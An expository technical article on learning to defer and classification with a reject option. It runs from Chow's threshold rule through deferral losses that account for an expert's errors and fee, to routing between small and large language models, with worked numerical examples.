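# Learning to defer: reject-option losses, their guarantees, and what happens when deferral shapes training

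## What a hand-off rule decides

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems which answer some cases themselves and pass the rest to an expert. The expert may be a person, such as a radiologist, or a larger and more expensive model. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how content moderation already works this way on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. A hand-off rule decides, case by case, which posts count as easy, and a bad rule can make poor use of both a good model and a good expert.

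### The parts of the system

Each case has an input x, such as a chest X-ray, a post, or a question to a chatbot, and a true label y, the correct answer, which the system does not know when it has to act. The classifier predicts a label from x, and the expert, when asked, gives an answer m. The deferral rule, which many papers call the rejector, is a function of x that decides whether to keep the case and use the classifier's answer or defer it and use the expert's.

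After a deferral, the expert's answer is final, even when it is wrong. This excludes decision aids, where a doctor reads a model's suggestion and then makes the decision. Mozannar and Sontag treat decision aids as the reverse problem, because the expert chooses whether to accept the classifier's answer.

The expert may have information that the model lacks. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer under that name in *Predict Responsibly*. They give the expert extra data that the model does not receive, perhaps because the data are private or would take too much computation to process. They also treat the expert as a fixed black box, so only the classifier and the deferral rule can adapt.

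### Costs and probabilities

To compare two rules, we assign a loss to each outcome. The usual loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and asking the expert adds a penalty f for the expert's time. A deferred case therefore has a loss of f if the expert is correct and f + 1 if not.

The rule has to act before anyone knows which of these it will be, so it can only use probabilities. Two patients can have X-rays that look the same to the classifier although only one of them has pneumonia. A conditional probability given x is the fraction of all cases with input x in which something holds. The two that matter here are the model accuracy q(x), which is the probability that the classifier's answer to x is correct, and the expert accuracy e(x), which is the same probability for the expert.

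The second, e(x), averages over the information that the expert has and the rule lacks. A doctor who has the patient's history may be certain in each case. The rule has no access to that history, so it can use only how often the doctor is right across all patients with this kind of X-ray, say 92% of the time.

The expected loss of a decision is its average cost over the look-alikes:

- keeping a case with input x costs 1 − q(x) on average;
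- deferring it costs f + 1 − e(x) on average.

For a whole system, one averages again over the cases as they arrive. With h for the classifier and r for the deferral rule, Mozannar and Sontag's loss, with a constant fee added, is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = keep} + (f + 1{m ≠ y}) · 1{r(x) = defer} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases and the expert's answers to them. Only one of the two terms applies to a given case. Mozannar and Sontag also allow the fee to vary with x, which would suit an expert who needs an hour for some cases and a minute for others.

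The Bayes-optimal rule is the function of x with the lowest expected loss. It still makes mistakes, because x seldom fully determines y.

### Rejecting and deferring

An older version of the problem has no expert. The system may reject a case, or abstain, which means it withholds an answer and incurs a fixed reject cost d, whoever handles the case afterwards. Since d is the same for every case, the rule needs only the probability that the classifier is wrong on x.

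When the expert can also be wrong, a hand-off rule needs to consider more than the model's confidence. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor for further tests. The model is poor at recognising amelanocytic melanoma, the kind without pigment, so a rule based only on its confidence would pass on every patient who might have it. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this kind, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor is especially good at recognising another illness, the model should pass on those cases even when its confidence is fairly high. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are more biased against a group of patients than the model's, the model should defer less often on that group.

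Rejection is a special case of deferral in which the expert is equally accurate on every input. Then e(x) is a constant e, and deferring always has an expected loss of f + 1 − e, which can serve as the reject cost d. With a fee of 0.05, d is 0.05 for an infallible expert and 0.15 for an expert who is right 90% of the time on every kind of case. Madras and colleagues prove the equivalence for an expert with constant loss.

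The distinction matters little when a clerk checks printed digits, because nearly everyone can read them and a single reject cost describes the clerk well enough. It matters more in medical diagnosis and in bail, another example in *Predict Responsibly*, where the judge decides every case the model defers and is unlikely to be equally good at all of them.

### From cheques to language models

The version with a fixed penalty for rejecting comes from machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the optimal design for a machine that identifies characters printed in magnetic ink and can reject a character when the signal is ambiguous. The paper, reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), weights every outcome separately, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. A reject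 carries a larger penalty than a correct reading and a smaller one than a wrong reading. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Chow wrote at IBM, describes how errors fall as rejects rise when a single threshold on the machine's confidence controls both. Rejected characters were rescanned or inspected by hand, and Chow pointed out that errors seldom fall by as many as rejects rise, since some of the rejected characters would have been read correctly. Chow's mathematics leaves out the person who inspects the rejects, whom Madras and colleagues later added to the model. Mozannar and Sontag then supplied a loss function that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, and proved that minimizing it gives the optimal pair. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) extends the theory to several experts,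 which may be human specialists or larger pre-trained models.

Language models have made the second kind of expert common. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) divides the systems that choose between models into routers and cascades. A router picks a model based on the query, before any model answers. A cascade lets a small model answer first and escalates to a bigger one if the answer seems inadequate. As described in *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), RouteLLM is a router that learns from human preference data which queries need the stronger model, while FrugalGPT is a cascade that learns an order in which to try its models and a scorer that determines whether to return an answer or continue.

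In the notation above, x is the query for a router and the query plus the small model's answer for a cascade. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) uses a cascade, with a weak model that runs locally and a much more capable one that handles deferred queries. Adding information to x cannot raise the expected loss of the best rule and may lower it, but a cascade has to spend compute on the weak answer before it can inspect it.

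A rule can also be given very little information. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that passes queries to human experts. Its deferral rule doesn't use the query or the answer, only a confidence level and the number of queries already waiting for an expert, which matters because the paper assumes that a queue costs money. One way to get a confidence level is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how many of the answers agree. Here q(x) is the share of correct answers at each confidence level. If the queue is the same, two queries on which the model is equally confident get the same treatment, even if one is in a field where the model is usually wrong. So a claim that a rule is optimal always means that it is optimal for a particular x.

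### What the training data contain

The standard training set for learning to defer is a list of triples (x, y, m), where x is the input, y is the true label and m is the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the (x, y) pairs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that each m is drawn from the expert's distribution of answers for that input and label. All of this data is collected before any deferral rule exists.

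A triple lets us calculate the loss from both keeping a case and deferring it. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia, the expert recorded "healthy", and the classifier answers "pneumonia". With a fee of 0.05, the loss is 0 for keeping the case and 1.05 for deferring it. For another triple, deferring may have the lower loss. Averages over many similar triples give estimates of q(x) and e(x), and a researcher can test any number of candidate rules on the same data.

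However, triples take a lot of work to collect, because the expert has to answer cases the system would never send them, including the easy ones, and the truth has to come from another source. Madras and colleagues found real decision data hard to obtain, so they simulated the decision-makers and called the result semi-synthetic data. Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-rays, and both synthetic and human experts for their image classification tasks. Much of the early experimental evidence therefore comes from experts whose mistakes the researchers designed. Such experts are fine for checking whether a method can exploit a pattern in the expert's errors, but they give less evidence about whether real experts err in patterns that a model can learn from x. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many decision-makers instead of recording a particular one, since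 they expect people's errors to show common trends.

When the expert is another model, one can in principle run every model on every query. Moslem and Kelleher call the result full-feedback data and note that it is costly to collect and to keep up to date as new models appear. The cheaper alternative is the log of a running system, which contains only the deployed model's answer to each query. The other answers are not missing at random, because the policy in force determined which model answered each query.

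The same problem is worse for a system that learns from its own hand-offs. When it defers a case, it gets the expert's answer, but when it keeps one, it records only x and the classifier's answer, and often gets no evidence of whether that answer was right. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the true label comes back only for deferred queries, and only after an expert has worked through the queue. They assume that experts are always correct, so m equals y. They contrast their system, which learns online, with earlier ones that learn from a fixed labelled dataset. With a fixed dataset, the rule depends on the data, but once the system is running, the data also depend on the rule, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

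### A worked example

Suppose there are three types of case, and x identifies the type but gives no other useful information. The consulting fee is 0.05. Each entry in the last two columns is the type's share of cases multiplied by the expected cost of keeping or deferring a case of that type. The column totals are therefore the costs per case of always keeping and always deferring.

| Type | Share of cases | Model accuracy q | Expert accuracy e | Cost if always kept | Cost if always deferred |
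|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0300 | 0.0900 |
| B | 25% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.0750 | 0.0325 |
| C | 15% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0675 | 0.0825 |
| All | 100% | 0.8275 | 0.8450 | 0.1725 | 0.2050 |

Over all cases, the expert is more accurate than the model, at 84.5% against 82.75%, so without a fee it would be better to defer every case than to keep every case. With the fee, keeping every case is better, with an average loss of 0.1725 per case against 0.205 for deferring every case. Deferring a random fraction p of cases gives an average loss of 0.1725 + 0.0325p, which is never lower than the loss from keeping them all.

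Any improvement has to come from treating the types differently, and the possible improvement is large. Type B makes up a quarter of the cases but more than two fifths of the loss from always keeping, and the expert is much better at it than the classifier. On type A, always deferring doubles the error rate and adds a fee. The classifier is right on only 55% of type C cases, so a rule based only on its confidence will defer these cases first, even though the expert gets half of them wrong.

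## Chow's rule: rejecting at a fixed cost

In the worked example, type B was an obvious candidate for handing off and type C was a doubtful one. Chow's rule treats them the same because it does not take the expert into account.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose there are K possible labels, and let p_k(x) be the probability that the true label is k when the input is x. The answer k is then correct with probability p_k(x). The best answer is the label with the largest probability, and a classifier that always gives it has accuracy

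q(x) = max_k p_k(x)

Keeping the case costs 1 − q(x) on average, and rejecting it costs the fixed amount d. The rule with the lowest expected loss therefore rejects x when

q(x) < 1 − d

and keeps it when q(x) is above 1 − d. If the two are equal, both choices cost the same.

Each input can be decided separately, because the system's loss is an average over cases and no decision changes the loss on another case. Choosing the option with the lower expected loss for every input therefore gives the lowest average. The same reasoning applies if the classifier doesn't always choose the most probable label, with q(x) as the probability that its answer is correct.

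With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. Only type A, at 0.95, is above it, so the rule keeps A and rejects B and C. The kept cases add 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to the average loss and the rejected cases add 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, for a total of 0.11. The average loss would be 0.1725 if every case were kept and 0.2 if every case were rejected. The total of 0.11 assumes a loss of 0.2 for every rejection, which is too low for type C if those cases go to an expert who gets half of them wrong.

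If the rejection cost d is high enough, the rule never rejects. K probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 1/K, so q(x) is at least 1/K and the expected loss from keeping a case is at most 1 − 1/K. Once d reaches that value, rejecting cannot lower the expected loss. The limit is 0.5 for two labels and 0.9 for the ten digits. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, apply Chow's rule to experiments that tell two quantum states apart. They find that if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error, an experimenter with an inconclusive measurement should pick one of the states at random. If rejecting has no cost, it is optimal to reject everything, so there is no reason to run the experiment.

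### Other costs

Charging 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer is only a choice of units. If a correct answer costs w_c, a rejection w_r and an error w_e, then keeping a case costs w_c·q + w_e·(1 − q) on average. Comparing this with w_r gives the same rule as before, with

d = (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c)

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to d, the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If misreading a cheque costs a bank €40 and checking it by hand costs €2, d is 0.05, and the machine should accept only readings that are at least 95% likely to be correct. The same formula covers schemes that award points for correct answers and deduct them for wrong ones, with points treated as negative costs.

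The range of probabilities in which Chow's rule rejects depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a missed pneumonia costs 1, a false alarm costs 0.2 and a rejection costs 0.1, and let p be the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Answering "healthy" then has an expected cost of p, and answering "pneumonia" has an expected cost of 0.2 × (1 − p). The option with the lowest expected cost is "healthy" when p is below 0.1, "pneumonia" when p is above 0.5, and rejection in between. If both errors cost 1, the rule would reject whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

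With these costs, the largest probability no longer determines the decision. The rule rejects a patient who is 80% likely to be healthy and keeps one who is only 60% likely to have pneumonia. It has to compare d with the expected cost of the best available answer,

r(x) = min_a Σ_k p_k(x) · cost(a, k)

where cost(a, k) is the cost of answering a when the truth is k. The limit on d changes as well. The two answers cost the same when p is 1/6, and each then costs 1/6, so a rejection that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

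### The error–reject curve

A bank that doesn't know its reject cost may still want to see what each possible threshold would do. Let R(d) be the share of all cases that the rule rejects, and E(d) the share of all cases that it keeps and gets wrong. As d falls, R rises and E falls, and plotting one against the other gives the error–reject curve. With three types of case, the curve has only four points:

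| Reject cost d | Types rejected | Reject rate R | Errors E, share of all cases | Errors, share of kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.45 | none | 0% | 17.25% | 17.25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | C | 15% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | B and C | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| below 0.05 | all | 100% | 0% | – |

Rejecting type C removes 0.45 errors per rejection. Rejecting type B as well removes 0.30 per additional rejection, and rejecting type A removes only 0.05. The returns always diminish because the rule rejects the riskiest cases first. Where the curve is smooth, its steepness at each point equals d, the error probability of the next case to be rejected.

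Chow used this fact in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* to calculate the error rate from the reject rate alone. Start at d = 0, where the rule rejects everything it isn't certain of, and raise d gradually. A case leaves the reject pile when d reaches its probability of error. The cases released at threshold t are therefore wrong with probability t, and if R falls by some small amount there, E rises by t times that amount. Adding up the contributions gives

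E(d) = −∫₀ᵈ t dR(t)

The minus sign is needed because R falls as t rises. In the example with d = 0.2, R falls once, by 0.60 at t = 0.05, so E is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, as in the table. At d = 0.4, a second fall of 0.25 at t = 0.30 adds 0.075, so E is 0.105. The average loss, E + d·R, is the area under R between 0 and d. For d = 0.2, this area is 1 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.11, the same figure as before.

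Combes and Ferrie give a continuous example with two quantum states so alike that even the best measurement misidentifies them 31% of the time if the experimenter must always answer. At a reject cost of 0.3, the optimal strategy, which also adjusts the measurement, rejects 72.4% of the trials and makes errors on 4.3% of them. The average loss is 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.724, or about 0.26. Eliminating all errors would require rejecting 92% of the trials. Errors on 4.3% of all trials amount to about 16% of the trials the experimenter keeps, so it matters which percentage a paper reports.

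Chow's formula is convenient because counting rejects requires no true labels. A bank can run its machine on a month of cheques, count how many characters it would reject at each threshold, and calculate an error rate without checking any of them. But the calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If the model's probability for type A is 95% but it is right only 90% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of 3% at d = 0.2, while the true rate is 6%. Testing on labelled data avoids this problem. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, studied the error-reject curves of digit readers from more than 25 organisations, which had submitted confidence data along with their classifications.

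A rougher calculation bounds the reject rate using only the error rate without rejection. Every case the rule rejects would have been wrong with probability above d, so the reject rate cannot exceed that error rate divided by d. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, prove this for two classes. In the example with d = 0.2, the bound is 0.1725 / 0.2, or 86%, far above the actual 40%. Hellman and Raviv use the bound to show that the reject rate falls exponentially with the number of independent observations of the same case. Rescanning a smudged character is unlikely to help that much, because both scans contain the same smudge and so are not independent.

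### Paying for rejections or capping them

It can be hard to put a number on d. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, mention applications where errors and rejections have costs in different physical units, as when one has to weigh a missed tumour against ten minutes of a radiologist's time. They compare three ways to state the problem:

- Pay per rejection: minimise the average cost of errors and rejections, given d. They call this the cost-based model.
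- Cap the rejection rate: keep at least a given share of cases, and minimise the error rate among those. This is the bounded-abstention model, and it suits a clinic whose radiologists can read only 50 scans a day.
- Cap the error rate: keep as many cases as possible while the error rate among them stays below a target. This is the bounded-improvement model, which suits a company that has promised its customers a certain accuracy.

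Capping the rejection rate is as old as the reject option. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate.

With a cap, one can no longer settle each input separately, because rejecting one case uses up some of the allowance for the others. Even so, Franc and colleagues prove that rules of one form solve all three problems. The classifier gives the answer with the lowest expected cost r(x), and the selection rule compares r(x) with a threshold τ:

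- if r(x) < τ, keep the case;
- if r(x) = τ, keep it with probability ν;
- if r(x) > τ, reject it.

The problems differ only in how τ and ν are set. With a fixed cost d per rejection, τ equals d and ν can take any value, so there is always an optimal rule that doesn't randomise. With a cap, τ and ν depend on how common each level of risk is. The result also holds for a classifier fixed in advance, even if it isn't optimal, with r(x) as its expected loss at x. Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, had already shown that the fixed-cost problem and the problem with a capped error rate have the same optimal rules, and had worked out how the reject cost relates to the target error rate.

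To see why ties need randomising, suppose a clinic with the three types of case can reject at most 25% of them. It first rejects type C, the riskiest, which makes up 15% of cases. It can then reject another 10%, but type B makes up 25% and all type B cases look equally risky, so the best it can do is reject each with probability 0.4. It then keeps 75% of its cases and errs on 10% of those. Without randomising, the best rule within the limit rejects only type C and errs on 12.4% of the cases it keeps.

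If the clinic instead caps the error rate among kept cases at 10%, it ends up with the same rule. This rule is also optimal when the rejection cost is 0.30, as is every other way of splitting type B. Without randomising, the clinic would have to reject all of type B to meet the error cap, and would keep only 60% of its cases instead of 75%. A hospital may still prefer that to choosing at random between two patients with identical scans.

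The clinic that promises an error rate of 10% keeps some cases that it gets wrong 30% of the time. The threshold τ is higher than the target because the many easy cases of type A bring the average down. A cap on the average error rate therefore does not cap the risk of error for any particular patient.

The clinic doesn't need to randomise ties if the risk r(x) varies continuously, so that no single value accounts for a noticeable share of cases. Ties do matter for coarse scores, such as the number of times a language model gives the same answer in five attempts.

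Since the rule only compares r(x) with a threshold, it works without the exact value of r(x). Any score that puts the cases in the same order will do, if the threshold is adjusted to match. Franc and colleagues call this a proper uncertainty score. A model that overstates all its probabilities may still rank its cases correctly, and a threshold tuned on labelled data can then correct for the overconfidence. Franc and colleagues also train scores for existing classifiers. One of their methods minimises a loss that approximates the average error rate among kept cases over all levels of coverage. In their experiments, this method consistently did better than common baselines, such as the largest class probability, and about as well as the best methods designed for particular kinds of model.

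A rule can meet a cap on the overall error rate and still fail one class completely. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, a system that calls everybody healthy is wrong only 2% of the time. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, therefore cap the error rate of each of the two classes separately and minimise the share of cases on which the system abstains. Their method learns a region of inputs for each class, large enough to meet that class's cap, and abstains where the two regions overlap.

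Randomising matters here too. Kalan and colleagues construct a problem in which a deterministic rule meets both caps without ever abstaining, but every deterministic rule that stays strictly below the caps must abstain on every input. Someone learning the rule from a sample can't aim for the caps that precisely, so they must either tolerate errors slightly above the caps or randomise. To randomise, they occasionally replace a learned region with the whole input space, which makes the system abstain more. The caps then hold on average over the random draws, and the extra abstention shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples.

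### When the probabilities are estimates

Nobody knows the class probabilities exactly, so the usual approach is to use the plug-in rule, which means estimating them from data and applying Chow's threshold to the estimates as if they were the true probabilities.

Suppose the estimate of q(x) is never off by more than ε. The plug-in rule can then go wrong only where the true q(x) is within ε of the threshold 1 − d. In those cases the worse option costs at most ε more than the better one, so the extra loss per case is at most

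ε × (share of cases with q(x) within ε of 1 − d)

If that share shrinks in proportion to εᵅ as ε falls, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε¹⁺ᵅ. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, α is 1, so halving the estimation error cuts the bound to a quarter. When fewer cases lie near the threshold, α is larger and the plug-in rule approaches the optimum faster. Herbei and Wegkamp analysed the rule under a condition of this kind in 2006.

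In the three-type example, the type nearest the threshold of 0.8 is B, at 0.70, so estimates with errors below 0.10 lead to the right decisions. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same observation for two classes and d = 0.2. Once we know that the probability of a positive label is above 0.8, the decision is the same whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. The paper uses this to develop a method that doesn't estimate the probabilities.

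Large errors in the estimated class probabilities, however, can make Chow's single threshold suboptimal, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. Such errors are likely where classes overlap, which is also where many of the doubtful cases are. In the paper's illustration, a model overestimates the probability of one class in the region of overlap and underestimates the probability of the other.

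Suppose a model reports 85% confidence for a group of patients it classifies as healthy but is right about 75% of them, and reports 75% confidence for a group it diagnoses with pneumonia but is right about 85% of them. With d = 0.2, it should reject the healthy group and keep the pneumonia group. A threshold of 0.8 does the reverse, and no other single threshold gets both right, because the reported probabilities are in the wrong order. Using a separate threshold for each prediction, such as 0.9 for "healthy" and 0.7 for "pneumonia", solves the problem.

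Fumera and colleagues state that for any reject rate there are class-specific thresholds that give at least the accuracy of Chow's rule. This must hold, because setting all the thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. The important question is how often different thresholds do strictly better, and by how much. For the general proof, they refer to an internal report of the University of Cagliari.

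They also tested class-specific thresholds on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five classes: sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network on 5,124 of the pixels and compared the two reject rules on the rest, at reject rates of up to 20%. Their search for thresholds starts with values low enough to reject nothing and repeatedly makes the change that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection, which doesn't guarantee the best set. Class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy with the nearest-neighbour classifier at every reject rate, and the results for the neural network were similar.

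However, they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the chance features of a particular test set more closely than one can, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new images. Still, the numerical example shows that the problem is real, and other evidence supports this. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* cites studies in which another rule did better than Chow's rule on real datasets. That rule picks two thresholds by minimising the total cost on an ROC curve, which plots true positives against false positives. In theory, the two rules are equivalent if one knows the probabilities.

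Setting one threshold per class doesn't change how cases are ranked within a class. If a model is overconfident about one kind of pneumonia and underconfident about another, both kinds share a threshold, and their cases may be ranked in the wrong order for rejection. Correcting the order requires a score that uses information from the input beyond the predicted label and its probability.

### Inputs unlike the training data

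Chow's derivation assumes that the true label is one of the K labels, and the probability estimates assume that new cases resemble the training data. A handwritten Z given to a digit reader violates the first assumption. The reader's ten probabilities must still add up to 1, and the Z may look enough like a 2 to get a probability of 0.97 for that digit. With d = 0.2, the rule accepts that label. A threshold high enough to reject the Z would also reject many digits that the reader classifies correctly.

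*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which withholds answers where mistakes are likely, from novelty rejection, which withholds them for inputs very different from the training data. Chow's rule performs only ambiguity rejection. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends the reject-option models to cover unfamiliar inputs as well. This requires information about the input beyond its class probabilities, because a digit classifier can give a letter Z the same ten probabilities as a neatly written 2.

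## The threshold when the expert charges a fee and makes mistakes

Chow's rule uses one reject cost d for every case. When an expert answers the rejected cases, the expected loss from deferring a case depends on how accurate the expert is on similar cases, so the threshold varies with the input x.

### The optimal rule

If we first average Mozannar and Sontag's system loss over all cases with the same x, it becomes

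L(h, r) = E[ (1 − q(x)) · 1{r(x) = keep} + (f + 1 − e(x)) · 1{r(x) = defer} ]

where E now averages only over x. As in Chow's problem, we can settle each input separately, so the best rule picks the smaller cost for each x. It defers when f + 1 − e(x) is less than 1 − q(x), or equivalently when

e(x) − f > q(x)

Deferring lowers the expected loss only if the expert is more accurate than the model by more than the fee. If the fee is 0.05 and the model is right 80% of the time on some kind of case, the expert has to be right more than 85% of the time on those cases.

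On the cases it keeps, the classifier should give the most probable label, just as it would without an expert. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this classifier and this deferral rule are jointly optimal when f is 0. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the version with a fee for a cascade of two fixed models, where the second model is the expert. The classifier can be chosen without regard to the expert only if it can be any function of x. A simpler classifier may do better by specialising in the cases it keeps, which is a reason to train it together with the deferral rule.

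If f + 1 − e(x) is the same number d for every x, the condition for deferring becomes Chow's rule, q(x) < 1 − d.

A wrong choice between the model and the expert on x increases the expected loss by |e(x) − f − q(x)|, the gap between the two options. The increase is therefore small near the threshold and large where the two options differ a lot.

The three-type example has a fee of 0.05:

| Type | q | e − f | Chow's rule, d = 0.2 | Optimal rule | Cost, Chow's rule | Cost, optimal rule |
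|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | keep | keep | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.87 | defer | defer | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | defer | keep | 0.0825 | 0.0675 |
| All | | | | | 0.1450 | 0.1300 |

A reject cost of 0.2 is a reasonable guess for this expert, because the average loss from deferring a case is 0.205. But with that cost, Chow's rule defers type C cases, which have a loss of 0.55 when deferred and only 0.45 when kept. This adds 0.10 to the loss on each type C case, and since these make up 15% of all cases, it raises the average loss by 0.015. The rule also defers 40% of cases instead of 25%.

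Changing d doesn't help. A threshold on the model's confidence can defer nothing, type C, types B and C, or everything. The average costs are 0.1725, 0.1875, 0.145 and 0.205 respectively, so no such threshold can do better than 0.145. An operator who starts cautiously, by deferring only the least confident cases (type C), does worse than one who never defers.

### Why low confidence is not enough

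Low confidence means the model is likely to be wrong, but deferring helps only if the expert is likely to be right. More exactly, e(x) − q(x) is the share of cases with input x where the expert would correct the model's wrong answer, minus the share where the expert would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The same problem arises in routing between a small and a large language model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) divides queries into three levels of difficulty. Both models answer easy queries correctly, only the large one answers medium queries correctly, and both fail on hard queries. Escalating to the large model helps only on medium queries, but a signal that tracks difficulty will rank hard queries highest for escalation.

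One signal tested was how much several sampled answers from the small model disagree in meaning. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. This is the probability that the signal ranks a random mistake above a random correct answer, and guessing would score 0.5. Routing with this signal was up to nine percentage points more accurate than escalating the same number of queries at random. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, escalation was the wrong remedy because neither model had the necessary knowledge.

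*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured whether low confidence predicts that a larger model will correct the answer. The study used three families of small open models and questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The average AUROC was 0.705 for classifying topics and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for a test of knowledge and reasoning, where the small models were often confident and wrong. On that test, sending the best half of the queries to the larger model, chosen with hindsight, would have given 33% to 36% accuracy, while routing by confidence gave 20% to 25%. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the questions are multiple-choice and no rule can predict which guesses will be lucky.

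A formula in Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, explains how a good detector of mistakes can be a poor guide to escalation. Let a₁ and a₂ be the overall accuracies of the small and large models. Let AUROC₁ measure how well the small model's confidence separates its own correct answers from its wrong ones, and let AUROC₂ measure how well that same confidence separates the large model's. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over random escalation is

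a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Suppose a small model is right 70% of the time, a large one is right 80% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. The gain is 6.3 percentage points if the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's success (AUROC₂ = 0.5), but only 1.5 points if it predicts both models' success equally well (AUROC₂ = 0.8).

Bouchard also simulated confidence scores with AUROC₁ fixed at 0.9, and varied how much they reflected difficulty shared by all the models. On a set of maths problems, as the shared part grew, AUROC₂ rose from 0.67 to 0.93 and the gain over random escalation fell from 3.9 points to −1.1. So escalating by a score can be worse than escalating at random, even when the score is excellent at detecting the small model's mistakes. Real scores did better than this extreme, and on five benchmarks, cascades of two models were on average 2.1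 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that if q(x) and q(x) − e(x) put the inputs in the same order, then thresholding the model's confidence gives the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate. An expert with constant accuracy satisfies this condition. So does an expert who is less accurate on inputs where the model is less accurate, provided that the expert's accuracy changes less than the model's from one input to another.

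For example, suppose the expert is right with probability e(x) = 0.5 + 0.4·q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model is right. The expert is then right 70% of the time where the model is right 50% of the time, and 86% where the model is right 90%. With a fee of 0.05, deferring is better when 0.45 + 0.4·q(x) > q(x), that is, when q(x) < 0.75. A single threshold on q(x) is therefore optimal, even though the expert's accuracy varies considerably with x.

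The three-type example does not meet the condition because the model beats the expert by five points both on type A, where it is confident, and on type C, where it is close to guessing.

The paper tests three situations in which confidence fails:

- **A specialist expert.** The first model could recognise all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second had trained on all the dog pictures but only a few of the others. A confidence threshold sent it many pictures that had nothing to do with dogs. When the second model had trained on everything, taking its confidence into account brought little improvement.
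- **Noisy labels.** The researchers gave random labels to the training images of up to 25 of 100 classes. Neither model can do better than chance on such cases, so deferring them wastes the fee, but they are the ones on which the first model is least confident.
- **A shift in the data.** Both models trained on data in which some classes had 500 images and others 50, and then faced a test with equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, so a good rule has to defer more of those.

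In each situation, the researchers trained a small network to estimate the second model's advantage from the first model's output, and it did better than the confidence threshold. Such a network can help only if the expert's errors are predictable from the network's input. If they aren't, the best estimate of e(x) is a constant, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

A quick check on a running cascade can miss cases where the expert is worse than the model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated scoring in education, states two conditions for escalation to improve results. The small model must do worse on the escalated cases than on those it keeps, and the large model must do better than the small one on the escalated cases. Chow's rule meets both conditions in the three-type example. On types B and C together, the expert is right 76% of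 the time and the model 64%, but the expert is worse on type C alone. An operator should therefore compare the two within smaller groups of cases.

### What belongs in the cost

Like d, the fee is expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies language-model agents that can either act on a prediction or pass the task to a person. Acting risks the cost of an error, and escalating incurs a labour cost. If the person's mistakes are not charged for, this is Chow's problem, with d equal to the labour cost divided by the error cost. Across the eight models tested, describing the costs in the prompt helped only when combined with extended thinking, in models capable of it. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will apply the right threshold just because its instructions mention the costs.

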